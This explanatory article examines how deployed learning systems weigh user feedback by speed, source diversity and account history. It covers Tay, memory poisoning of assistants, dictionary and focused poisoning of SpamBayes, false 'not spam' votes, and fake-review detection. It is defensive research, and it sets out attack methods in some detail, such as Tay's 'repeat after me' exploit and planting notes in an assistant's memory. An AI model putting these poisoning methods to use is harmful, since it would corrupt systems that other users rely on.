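# How much influence should each user's feedback have on a deployed AI system? Speed, source diversity and account history as weights

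## How deployed systems learn from users, and what can be weighted

Many computer systems keep learning from their users after release. Email filters adjust to the messages that users report as spam, video sites reorder their suggestions based on clicks, and companies retrain chatbots on conversations and ratings. This lets a system adapt to tastes and abuses that nobody foresaw. It also lets each user influence what other people get, and some users are careless or have a reason to mislead. The operator therefore has to decide how much each input should count. Useful evidence includes how fast the inputs arrive, how many independent people sent them, and how those people's accounts have behaved before.

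Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter on 23 March 2016, is an early and much-cited failure. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft promised that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it, and that it would record conversations to suit its speech to each person. Tay was posting racially and politically inflammatory messages within hours, and Microsoft took it offline after sixteen hours. A spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", as eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reported, and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised on 25 March for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets". Microsoft did not explain in either statement what Tay had learned, from whom, or whether users' messages had changed the underlying model.

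MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives a more detailed account than Microsoft does. It says that Tay's chats with users served as training data, that attackers skewed this data with a "repeat after me" command, and that the slurs came back in conversations with other people. If so, Microsoft had to decide whose messages the bot should learn from, whereas it could have just removed the command if Tay had only repeated slurs when told to.

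Security researchers call it *poisoning* when someone gives a learning system inputs meant to make it behave as that person wants. NIST (2025), the American standards agency, limits the term to attacks during training, in which someone inserts or alters training examples. Here we also use it for text that an attacker plants in an assistant's memory.

### Three routes from a user to a system's behaviour

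First, user input can change a model's weights, the millions or billions of internal numbers that training adjusts. These are different from the weight an operator gives to a person's feedback, which is a single number attached to an input. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on users' conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who have opted out can still send feedback with a thumbs up or down, and that feedback includes the entire conversation. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found a feedback mechanism in 32, most often thumbs up and thumbs down buttons.

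Ratings usually influence a language model through *preference tuning*, which makes approved answers more likely and disapproved answers less likely. In one common version, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) explains two methods that don't use a reward model. One learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the other needs only a yes or no for each answer, which is what a thumbs button supplies.

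A change to shared weights reaches everyone who uses the model, and it is hard to undo. Training blends thousands of inputs into the same numbers, so engineers cannot simply subtract one person's ratings afterwards. They can restore an earlier copy, which loses everything else the model has learned since, or retrain without the suspect data. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tells users that a conversation they delete will not be used in future training, but deleting it does not change a model that has already trained on it.

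Recommender systems learn from users by a second route, through scores. *From Sessions to Serving* (2026) describes a commercial recommender that represents each user by features drawn from the current session and past activity, and trains on logged pairs of users and items. A click in such a system shifts what that user sees next, and once it enters the training log it can also shift what others see. Scores are easier to repair than a language model's weights, because the operator can delete the bad clicks from the log and recompute the scores. Some damage remains after this repair, because a false score will already have put an item in front of real people, whose clicks on it are genuine.

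The third route is *persistent memory*, which is text that an assistant stores in one session and retrieves in later ones, without any change to the model's weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that production assistants overwhelmingly rely on such memory and leave per-user weights frozen. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and an external memory of verdicts and corrections solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed. A stored note normally affects one user, or one team if the team shares the memory, and deleting the note ends its effect on later answers. But a harmful note can continue to influence the assistant until somebody finds it, and MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* lists planting such notes as an attack technique.

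One reason engineers move material from memory into weights is that assistants compress their notes when they run short of space, and compression loses information. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* found that 36.8% of the knowledge remained after three rounds of compression, compared with 80.4% when it was trained into the weights. *Route to Remember* (2026) proposes also using the weights to store habits and workflows that thousands of users share. A note that belonged to one user, who could delete it, would then become part of a model that serves everyone.

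### Arrival, updates, sources and history

*Velocity* is the rate at which inputs arrive from an account, from a group of accounts or about one item. Two hundred spam reports about the same newsletter in ten minutes are a high-velocity signal. *Update speed* is how soon and how strongly new inputs change the deployed system. A filter that retrains every hour has a higher update speed than one that retrains every month, if each retraining changes the filter by the same amount.

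Feedback velocity is how fast feedback arrives, and update speed is how soon the system trains on it. People often confuse them because both are loosely "speed". In Kongsilp's experiments, a small shopping agent attempted 30 tasks a day, received a simulated user's reaction after each one, and trained once a night. If all 30 reactions had arrived in the same minute, the velocity would have been far higher but the update speed would have been the same. Slow updating doesn't filter feedback by itself, but it gives the operator time to inspect it. If ten thousand coordinated ratings arrive at noon and the system trains at midnight, the operator has twelve hours to look at them. A system that updates immediately leaves no time for this, and even a trickle of bad inputs can change its behavior.

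Engineers can also adjust the strength of each update. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyses a family of methods in which each update balances the error on the new data against the distance from the previous model. If engineers give the distance more weight, the model changes less with each update, whether or not the new data are poisoned.

*Source diversity* is the number of independent sources behind a signal, so forty complaints sent by one person from forty accounts have a source diversity of one. To count sources, an operator needs *provenance*, the record of the account, channel, device, document or tool that each input came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for reports that repeat one another, which is to trace each report to the observation it rests on and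 count every observation once. Two small language models with ordinary training on the task did not follow this rule. After eight reports that added no evidence, their estimates had drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 73%. Training on matched examples removed about nine tenths of the drift. But the researchers told the models in each prompt which reports derived from which, and a company that receives forty complaints seldom has that information.

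The standard way to fake source diversity is to use *Sybil accounts*, which one party runs while posing as separate people. Operators respond by tying identities to something scarce. Tor, a network of relays that conceals where internet traffic comes from, limits the number of relays per internet address, which makes false identities more expensive but does not detect them. *Identity Amortization* (2026) records that the limit rose from two to four in February 2023 and to eight at the end of June. The two increases cut the number of addresses an attacker needs for 80 relays from 40 to 10.

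*Account history* means an account's age, past activity and past accuracy: an address that has sent nine correct spam reports and one mistaken one has a short but good history. Huang and colleagues' model turns such a record into a number. It follows from their formula that the first new report from a source should multiply the odds of the reported answer by

(past correct reports + 1) / (past wrong reports + 1).

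If a user has been right nine times and wrong once, their report multiplies the odds that a claim is true by a factor of 5, which raises an even chance to 83%. If the user has no record, the factor is 1 and the report leaves the odds unchanged.

A system that ignores new accounts also ignores honest new users, and it makes old accounts worth buying. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) warns that a *reputation*, a score computed from past behaviour, becomes a tradeable asset once identities can change hands. It also cites a mathematical result that no reputation formula treating all accounts alike can be proof against Sybil accounts, although some formulas can be if someone first chooses a set of trusted accounts.

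### What a weight does

For a system that learns by training, an operator can write all such judgments into one expression, the weighted loss:

L(θ) = Σᵢ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's internal numbers, and ℓᵢ(θ), the loss on input *i*, measures how badly the model's present behaviour fits that input. Training adjusts θ to make the total L small. The weight wᵢ sets how much the fit to input *i* matters. An input with a weight of 1 counts in full, and ten identical inputs with a weight of 0.1 have the same effect as one with a weight of 1. An input with a weight of 0 has no effect on training, so the model does not learn the opposite of it.

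Kongsilp's agent learned from attempts that a separate model judged successful based on the user's reactions. Clear praise counted in full, a reaction like "fine, next" counted half, and silence or a vague remark counted for nothing.

*Influence* is how much an input, or all the inputs from one source, changes the model's behaviour, and it depends on more than the weight of each input. A thousand Sybil accounts weighted at 0.1 have as much combined influence as a hundred honest users weighted at 1 if both groups make the same request. With the usual loss functions, an input that contradicts the model's present behaviour also produces a larger correction than one of equal weight that agrees with it. An operator who wants to limit influence therefore has to check combined weights and the finished model as well as individual weights.

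### Where a rule can act

An operator can refuse a user's input, delay it, lower its weight, limit the total from one source, or test the updated model before releasing it. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, tried several of these measures on small language models that learned from a stream of true and false claims.

A learner that selected whatever was new to it, without checking whether it was true, later asserted 84–93% of all the lies in the stream. When a judge had to approve each claim first, more accurate judges kept out more of the lies. Real language models used as judges were cautious and rejected true claims that came without a source, so the learner also missed facts it should have had.

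Metales and Grabenheinrich also tested delay, by holding back any claim that contradicted a confident answer from the original model. This reduced the judge's work by 43%. But the measure barely distinguished lies about known facts from legitimate updates to them, because both contradict the model. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Delay is useful if something more reliable than the model's own answers, such as a person or a trusted document, determines in the meantime whether the claim is true.

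Lowering a weight suits inputs that are doubtful but may be useful. However, a thousand low-weight accounts can still have a large combined influence, so some operators add a *contribution cap*, a limit on the total weight of one account or source.

The last point is the *release gate*, a set of tests that an updated model must pass before it replaces the one in use. *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer* (2026) proposes a strict gate for a security tool. The process runs automatically up to the gate, but a human must approve each model before it reaches users, and engineers must first try the change that takes the fewest resources and is easiest to reverse. What a gate catches depends on its tests. NIST notes that poisoning which degrades a whole model usually shows up in standard accuracy figures, but poisoning aimed at a few cases is notoriously hard to defend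 against. Metales and Grabenheinrich found the same on a small scale. Their tests of unrelated knowledge lowered the share of new facts learned, from 80% to 74%, but did not filter out the lies, because a lie about one fact barely affects the others.

### Careless, hostile and unusual users

All these rules need a way to tell good inputs from bad ones, but the two often look the same to the operator. A saboteur, a person who hits the wrong thumb and someone who understood the question differently all leave identical records. When Frik and colleagues interviewed 13 eBay users, they disagreed on whether the thumbs referred to the text they had just received or to the whole feature. Hostility accounts for only part of the poor material. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) had paid raters judge messages that the public had sent to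 a Meta chatbot. The raters found 31% of them poor, and fewer than half of those were rude or inappropriate.

Distrusting users who often disagree with everyone else, or with the model, also penalizes honest dissenters. Ju and colleagues tested a rule that discarded everything from any user whose labels differed too often from a model's predictions. When all the users were honest, the rule raised the error rate from 4% to 6%.

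Sincere users can also give misleading feedback. Kongsilp ran a second set of trials with simulated customers who could see the conversation but not whether the agent had done the job in the database. The model that interpreted their reactions did so correctly, but 80% of the lessons it passed on came from failures for which the customers had thanked the agent. Checking sincerity or account history would not have removed those lessons, because the customers meant what they wrote.

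*Concept drift* is a real change in what a system is meant to learn, such as a new kind of spam. The first users to report it look like outliers compared with earlier data. If the system ignores them, it becomes outdated, but if it readily learns from unusual reports, attackers can exploit that. NIST gives the example of systems that detect cyberattacks on industrial plants, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings because a plant's normal readings change over time. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to accept them, so that it misses a later attack.

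## Spam filters trained on users' reports

Email filters have learned from their users since the early 2000s, and spammers make money if they can mislead the filters. Researchers have studied SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads, especially closely. *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019) reports that the filter in Mozilla's Thunderbird uses the same learning algorithm. SpamBayes trains on messages labelled as spam or legitimate, then sorts new mail into spam, legitimate and "unsure".

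### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits a message into words and other fragments and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. The method is one that Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, adapted from a proposal by the programmer Paul Graham. The raw score of a word *w* is

p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

where b(w) is the share of spam training messages that contain the word and g(w) is the share of legitimate ones that do. A word that occurs in 2% of spam and 0.5% of legitimate mail scores 0.8.

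On this formula a word that the filter has met only once, in a spam message, would score 1. Robinson therefore pulls the scores of rare words towards a neutral value:

f(w) = (s · x + n · p(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, x is the score assumed for an unknown word, and s sets how much weight to give that assumption. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that has appeared only in spam gets a score of 0.75 after one message and about 0.95 after ten.

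SpamBayes then combines the scores of the most informative words into one score for the message, and two thresholds on that score separate the three categories. The formulas do not depend on who sent a training message.

### Poisoning the filter with 1% of its training mail

In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed how an outsider could exploit this. They assumed an organisation that trains one SpamBayes filter on everyone's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week. The attacker has no account there and sends spam, which the organisation correctly labels.

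In their *dictionary attack*, each message contains tens of thousands of words that also occur in ordinary mail. Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "quarterly" occurs in one of the spam messages and 20 of the legitimate ones. The word's raw score is 0.05. Training on 101 attack messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.83. The score of a very common word, one that occurs in 100 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, rises only from 0.05 to 0.09. But most legitimate messages also contain many less common words, which now count as evidence of spam.

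Nelson and colleagues tried the attack with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When messages containing it made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

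The 1% is a share of messages, and these messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the other training mail. Capping the number of messages from a source is therefore a poor way to limit its influence unless the cap also accounts for message length.

In a *focused attack*, the attacker tries to hide one particular message from its recipient. A contractor who wants a client to miss a rival's bid could send the client spam containing the names of the rival, its products and its staff. Nelson and colleagues tested this on 20 target messages, with a training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack messages. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target, the filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

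Weighting reports by the labeller's track record would not have stopped either attack, because the labeller was honest and the labels were correct. The operator would have needed to consider where each message came from as well as who labelled it.

### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed measuring how much a message would harm the filter before accepting it for training. Their defence, Reject On Negative Impact, draws 20 messages from the existing mail as a training set and 50 more as a test set. It trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the new message, then compares their mistakes on the 50. It does this for five random draws and rejects the message if the average damage is large. One message among 20 has a much larger effect than one among 10,000, so the small training set makes the damage easier to see.

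In a preliminary experiment, every dictionary attack message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average. The most harmful of 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by 4.4. A threshold between these figures caught all the attack messages and rejected none of the ordinary ones. But the gap is fairly narrow, and an attacker might stay below the threshold by using shorter word lists, though they would then have to send more messages.

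The defence failed against focused attacks. The message the attacker wants to block has not arrived yet, so a test set of old mail may show no damage. Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's thresholds to compensate for poisoning. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam category, but the filter then labelled almost all real spam "unsure", even when only 1% of the training messages were hostile.

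### False "not spam" votes

Web mail users can also tell the provider that a message in their junk folder is legitimate. A spammer with accounts on the service can do this for their own spam. *Misleading learners* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2009) showed that poisoning the training data of the SpamBayes filter could let spam into the inbox as well as keep legitimate mail out.

Honest users seldom press the "not spam" button, so relatively few false reports can make up a large share of the "not spam" total. Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, studied a sample of reports from a large email provider, with about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day but only 30,000 "not spam" reports. An attacker who added 10,000 false reports in a day would account for less than 1% of the total if they were "spam" reports, but a quarter if they were "not spam" reports.

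Spammers have tried to mislead filters with false reports on a large scale. *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) described a lawsuit in which Microsoft alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts on its web mail service, Hotmail, and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Other spammers hijacked real users' accounts. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of votes at a large web mail provider and detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Account history is weak protection against hijacking, because a hijacked account keeps its owner's good record.

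Spammers have used the same tactic against Google's Gmail, marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew its filter. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but does not say how many accounts took part or whether the attempts changed what reached people's inboxes.

A sudden rise in reports would not by itself have identified these attempts. Bursztein (2016), in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users*, writes that it is not uncommon for Gmail to face 40 times as many attacks as on the previous day. Honest reports presumably surge too, so a filter that discounted reports because they arrived quickly would learn least when a new spam campaign began. Slower updates would also leave users exposed for longer.

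### Limiting what one account can contribute

Bursztein recommends three countermeasures for systems that learn from user reports. The first is to prevent a small group of users or IP addresses from supplying a large fraction of the training data. An operator can limit how many reports each user contributes, or give a user's later reports less weight.

Suppose 10,000 honest accounts send one report each and 20 hostile accounts send 500 each. Without a limit, half of the reports are hostile. If the operator caps each account at five reports, the hostile accounts contribute 100 of the remaining 10,100, or about 1%. To get back to 50%, the attacker would need 2,000 accounts.

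With decaying weights, an account's first report could count 1, its second 1/2, its third 1/3 and its *n*th 1/*n*. An account that sends 500 reports then has a total weight of

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/500 ≈ 6.8

| Rule | Total weight of an account with 500 reports | Hostile share with 20 such accounts | Such accounts needed for a 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 500 | 50% | 20 |
| *n*th report counts 1/*n* | 6.8 | 1.3% | 1,473 |
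| Cap of five reports | 5 | 1.0% | 2,000 |
| Cap of one report | 1 | 0.2% | 10,000 |

Under the cap of five, an attacker gains nothing from a sixth report. Under the decaying rule, further reports add very little. Sending 5,000 reports instead of 500 raises an account's weight from 6.8 to 9.1.

The operator must also decide what period the cap covers. If the cap is five reports a day and each honest user sends one report a month, the 20 hostile accounts can send 3,000 reports in 30 days while staying within the cap. Those reports would make up 23% of the month's total.

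To cap the influence of an account that files 500 reports, the operator can keep the first five and discard the rest, or keep them all and give each a weight of 0.01 in the loss. The total weight is the same, but the second method retains some information from every report, including those about spam that appeared late in the period.

A cap forces an attacker to acquire more accounts instead of sending more reports from each one. The attacker in the example, who could otherwise use a program to send reports from 20 accounts, would need 2,000 that look like separate users. Bursztein says that the widespread use of rate limits is a major reason for the black markets in accounts and internet addresses, so the strength of a cap depends partly on the price of accounts in those markets. A cap would have done little against the scheme that Microsoft described, because the spammers already had millions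 of accounts.

### What caps cost honest reporters

In this example the cap removes no honest reports, because each honest user sends only one. Suppose instead that 100 of the 10,000 honest users are diligent and send 100 reports each. The honest total would then be 19,900 reports, and a cap of five would cut it to 10,400, a loss of 48%, all from the diligent users.

Zheleva and colleagues' data suggest that reliable reporters are worth keeping. They assembled a group of 34,803 users with good records, fewer than 1% of the provider's accounts. On an average day, the group reported 43.8% of the known spam campaigns that had got past the existing filter, counting a campaign if at least one member reported it. Members also reported faster, sending 92% of their reports within a day of the message's arrival, compared with 83.5% for other users. When the researchers required reports from more than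 one member, the share of campaigns the group identified dropped significantly, so requiring greater source diversity would have let more spam through.

Their alternative to an equal cap is to let accounts earn influence. Each user has a trust score between 0 and 1, and a message counts as spam once the combined trust of the people who reported it passes a threshold. The score changes as follows:

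- after an early and correct "spam" report: new trust = old trust + α · (1 − old trust)
- after a "not spam" report on a message that trusted users have identified as spam: new trust = old trust − β · old trust

A user can gain trust only once per period, such as a day, but loses it for every wrong "not spam" report. If α is 0.1 and the system trusts only users who score at least 0.9, a new account needs 22 days of correct reports to qualify. If β is 0.9, one wrong report then cuts its score from 0.9 to 0.09.

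Zheleva and colleagues simulated these settings with 1,000 users, 15% of them malicious. The rule kept the malicious users out of the trusted group but also excluded 22% of the honest ones. When malicious users sent more correct reports to build up their scores, more of them entered the group. The test on real reports could not measure how well the rule resists this behaviour, because nobody was trying to manipulate the system. Cloudmark's *Reputation-Based Approach for Efficient Filtration of Spam* describes a similar design in the security company's own product, which weights reports by the reporter's reputation and then updates that reputation according to the reporter's accuracy.

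### Choosing who votes and on which messages

Microsoft also invites some users of Outlook.com, the successor to Hotmail, to join a voting panel called Spam Fighters. At most once a day, it sends members a copy of a message from their own mail, asks whether it is spam, and compares their answers with those of other members. Word to the Wise's *Engagement filters for B2B mail* (2017) quotes Terry Zink, who worked on email at Microsoft, as saying that the filter learns from the combined votes across many features of a message, including the sending address, the text and the attachments. ClickZ's *Hotmail's People Factor Sets the Rules* reports that Microsoft chose members of the Hotmail panel at random, accepted no volunteers and required accounts to be at least six months old.

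Microsoft's panel limits each account to one vote a day and doesn't let members choose which message they vote on. An attacker with 20 accounts cannot enrol them at will, let alone cast 500 votes for a single campaign. But an attacker with millions of accounts would probably receive some invitations by chance, and could fill those accounts' inboxes with their own spam to make Microsoft likely to ask about it.

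Microsoft's *Fighting Junk Email* explains that ordinary junk reports from users also help determine whether the company blocks or filters later messages from the same sender. A competitor could exploit this by reporting a legitimate newsletter. Bursztein advises operators never to link feedback directly to a penalty, and to check first whether the reports are authentic and whether other evidence supports them.

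Reports can also help spammers if the provider passes them on. Microsoft sends them to participating senders, and its *Services for Senders and ISPs* presents this as a way for businesses to clean up their mailing lists. In the 2010 lawsuit, Microsoft alleged that the spammers had abused this service to evade its filters. Bursztein recommends giving potential attackers as little feedback as possible, as late as possible.

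Google now uses a language model to review spam reports. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* (December 2024), a model trained on phishing, malware and spam increased the amount of spam Gmail blocks by 20%, and the amount of reported spam it reviews each day about a thousandfold. Google can therefore examine far more of the reported messages instead of relying only on who reported them. However, a model trained on known spam may overlook a new kind that users have correctly recognised.

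### Checking the retrained filter

Bursztein's other two countermeasures test the filter after retraining. The first compares the new filter with the one in use. Engineers can run both on the same incoming mail, try the new one on a fraction of the traffic, or test it on past mail. If the new filter lets through far more mail from one group of senders than the current one does, they can investigate before releasing it. They still have to work out whether the change comes from an attack or from concept drift.

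The second is a curated test set, which Bursztein calls a "golden dataset". It contains known attacks and a representative sample of normal messages, and a new filter must classify them accurately before it goes into use. This test complements a contribution cap because it doesn't depend on how many accounts an attacker controls. If false votes from 100,000 accounts make a new filter accept scams that are in the test set, it fails the test and is not released.

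Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the security company Kaspersky tested such checks by attacking its own filter. Its researchers created spam that imitated the technical headers of one company's email, so that the retrained filter would quarantine the company's real messages. The usual accuracy measures barely changed. A more sensitive comparison of the old and new filters' scores on legitimate mail detected most of the attacks but missed one designed to take effect later.

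Kaspersky's test data contained the same proportion of poisoned messages as the training data, and the same false link between such headers and spam. A curated test set avoids this problem if trusted staff choose and label its messages independently of user reports. But Securelist warns that the set may become outdated as email changes. Staff must therefore keep adding new examples, and find them in a way that attackers cannot easily influence.

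## Online reviews: fraudulent bursts and sincere ones

Sites such as Amazon, Yelp and the game store Steam combine customers' reviews into a score that later customers see. Some sellers pay for good reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* studied Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers on Facebook, and found a significant but short-term rise in the products' average ratings and numbers of reviews. It also used a temporary change in Amazon's policy to show that manipulated ratings have a large effect on sales.

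Most review sites accept one review of an item from each account, which is already a strict contribution cap. Posting 300 fake reviews therefore takes 300 accounts, whether invented, hijacked or hired. If the reviews all appear at once, their speed can expose the fraud, but 300 honest customers may also write in the same week because they saw the same advertisement or are angry about the same decision.

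### Comparing an item with its own past

Ten reviews in a day are normal for a popular phone but unusual for a garlic press, so a burst detector needs a baseline for each item. In *Exploiting Burstiness in Reviews for Review Spammer Detection*, Fei, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013) used the product's mean number of reviews per two-week period, calculated from its first review to its last. They smoothed the counts into a curve, found its peaks, and discarded any at or below the mean. They treated each remaining peak, and the neighbouring periods that were also above the mean, as a burst.

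For example, a product with 104 reviews over two years averages two per period. If two consecutive periods contain 15 and 9 reviews and the periods on either side contain one each, the detector reports a burst of 24 reviews.

Fei and colleagues did not treat a burst as proof of fraud, since a successful television commercial can also cause one. They assumed only that the people in a burst are mostly of the same kind, either spammers or genuine customers. To work out which, they looked at each reviewer's behaviour:

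- how many of the reviewer's purchases Amazon had verified
- how far their ratings differed from other people's
- how similar their reviews were to one another
- how many of their reviews fell in bursts, and how close together they wrote them

The method then linked everyone who appeared in the same burst and adjusted each person's probability of being a spammer based on who they were linked to.

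In 210,761 Amazon reviews of software, the detector found 10,251 bursts, which included reviews by 4,465 people who had written more than one review. The method labelled 508 of these people as spammers and 794 as genuine. It put the other 71% in a mixed class, so a site that deleted every burst would have removed many reviews by people the method had not labelled as spammers.

Nobody knew which reviewers were spammers, so the researchers asked three employees of an online shopping site to judge samples of 50 reviewers. On average, the judges agreed with 38 of 50 "spammer" labels and considered one of the 50 "genuine" reviewers a spammer. When the researchers grouped reviewers by behaviour but ignored who had appeared in bursts together, the judges agreed with only 14 of 50 spammer labels. These verdicts are weaker evidence than known cases of fraud would be, because the researchers had told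 the judges to look for signs such as unusual posting activity.

The method also cannot assess someone who has written only one review. For such reviewers, Xie and colleagues (2012) proposed a detector that tracks an item's average rating, number of reviews and share of one-time reviewers.

### Accounts that act in step

A business that sells fake feedback usually uses the same accounts for many customers. *Lockstep detectors* look for these groups of accounts. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes one that Facebook used to find dishonest Likes on the Pages of businesses and other organisations. It searches for at least *n* accounts that have all Liked the same *m* Pages, with the Likes on each Page falling within a short time window. A looser version also catches accounts that match on most of the Pages.

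Each Page has its own window, and the windows can be months apart, so an attacker cannot clear an account's record by waiting between customers.

Facebook keeps its real settings secret, but the researchers gave an example with 20 accounts, five Pages and a window of one week. An attacker with 1,000 accounts can use all of them on four Pages. On each further Page, only 19 of them can act within the same week, or just under three a day. If the attacker has 100 Pages to promote, the total number of quick Likes is

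4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824

instead of 100,000. Facebook could not impose such a tight limit on individuals without hindering ordinary users. An attacker could do better by varying which accounts appear together, but the best way to do this was an unsolved mathematical problem when Beutel and colleagues wrote.

Facebook's staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups that CopyCatch had caught in February 2013, and found that all 22 had used deceit. Only five consisted of fake accounts. In the other 17, attackers had taken over real people's accounts, most often through malicious browser extensions. As with hijacked email accounts, checking account history would not have exposed them. Facebook removed some of the caught accounts' Likes from the previous month and stopped them from Liking Pages for a month, which also penalised people whose computers had been infected.

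Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, extended the idea to actions that an account can repeat, such as logging in or uploading photos. Their system, SynchroTrap, counts two actions as a match if they have the same target or come from the same internet address, and occur within a set time of each other, such as an hour. It then compares two accounts over a longer period, such as a week:

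similarity = matched actions / all distinct actions of the two accounts

If two accounts perform ten actions each and eight match, their similarity is the 8 matching actions divided by the 12 distinct ones, or 0.67. SynchroTrap groups similar accounts, and Facebook acted only on large groups because almost all the accounts in groups of more than 200 turned out to be malicious.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed at least 99% of the accounts as malicious. They could not tell how many malicious accounts the system had missed.

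Facebook's existing detectors, which looked for abrupt changes in activity, had missed about 87% of the accounts that SynchroTrap found in the three uses where Cao and colleagues could compare the results. Looking for sudden increases in activity is therefore a poor way to detect groups that act steadily.

Li, Fei and colleagues (2016) worked with a researcher at the Chinese review site Dianping to apply similar reasoning to reviews in *Modeling Review Spam Using Temporal Patterns and Co-bursting Behaviors*. *Co-bursting* means that several accounts become active on the same items during the same short periods.

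### What separates fake reviews from real ones

To measure how well a detector works, researchers need reviews they know are fake. Many have used Yelp's decisions, since Yelp hides suspicious reviews from its main listings but lets the public read them. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) collected about 64,000 reviews of Chicago-area hotels and restaurants, of which Yelp had filtered 14%. They trained models to predict Yelp's decision, using equal numbers of filtered and unfiltered reviews.

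Models that used only the text were at most 68% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Models that used only the reviewers' behaviour reached about 83%, and the best combination of the two reached 86%. Among people with filtered reviews, 75% had written six or more reviews in one day, while 90% of the others had never written more than three in a day.

Yet the number of reviews in a day was not essential to the models. Without it, accuracy for restaurants fell from 86.1% to 84.4%, while removing review length reduced accuracy to 81.8%. A reviewer who posted fewer reviews a day could still have stood out for writing short, similar and almost always positive ones.

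The 86% figure also overstates how useful the model would be on Yelp, where filtered reviews are a minority. The published results for restaurants imply that the model flagged about 87% of the filtered reviews and 16% of the others. If those rates held for all the restaurant reviews, Yelp would have kept more than half of the reviews the model flagged.

Mukherjee and colleagues measured agreement with Yelp's filter, which may itself be wrong. Luca and Zervas (2016) also used the filter to identify suspicious reviews in *Fake It Till You Make It*, a study of Boston restaurants. They found that suspicious positive reviews were more common when a restaurant had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and that independent restaurants had more of them than chains. These restaurants have more incentive to cheat, so the pattern gives some support to the filter's labels. But it could also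 arise if the filter is stricter with inexperienced reviewers and if small restaurants attract more of them.

In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) obtained better labels by observing the fraud directly. On a typical day in 2020, they found about 23 Facebook groups in which Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. Each had about 16,000 members and 568 requests a day. Recruits bought the product and wrote a five-star review, and the seller then refunded the price, sometimes with a commission. Amazon can verify these purchases because they are real, so verified purchases offer little protection, though Fei and colleagues considered them their most reliable evidence.

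Research assistants working for He and colleagues sampled about 1,500 products from the groups. The researchers compared these with 2,714 competing products that appeared in the same search results, and tested how well different kinds of evidence distinguished the two sets.

| Evidence | Known buyers of reviews detected | Comparison products correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers shared with other products | 79.7% | 83.9% |
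| Timing, star ratings and other metadata | 74.8% | 85.8% |
| Words in the reviews | 55.9% | 92.9% |
| Images | 34.3% | 79.2% |
| All of these | 83.2% | 88.1% |

The most useful single measure was the *clustering coefficient*. Suppose a product shares reviewers with four others. Those four can form six pairs, and if five of the pairs also share reviewers, the coefficient is 5/6. Such overlaps are uncommon among ordinary products, which draw their reviews from millions of customers. They are more common among products with bought reviews, because the sellers depend on the much smaller number of people willing to write reviews for money.

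Shared reviewers were only slightly better evidence than metadata in this test. He and colleagues' stronger argument is that sellers can easily change the timing or wording of reviews but cannot easily find new reviewers. The combined model also flagged about 12% of the comparison products, which counted as errors, although some of those sellers may have bought reviews undetected.

He and colleagues also searched for suspicious clusters without using the Facebook labels. According to UCLA Anderson Review, they examined all 65,000 products in Amazon's home and kitchen category and flagged about 1,500. Their model then rated a large share of those as products whose sellers had likely bought fake reviews.

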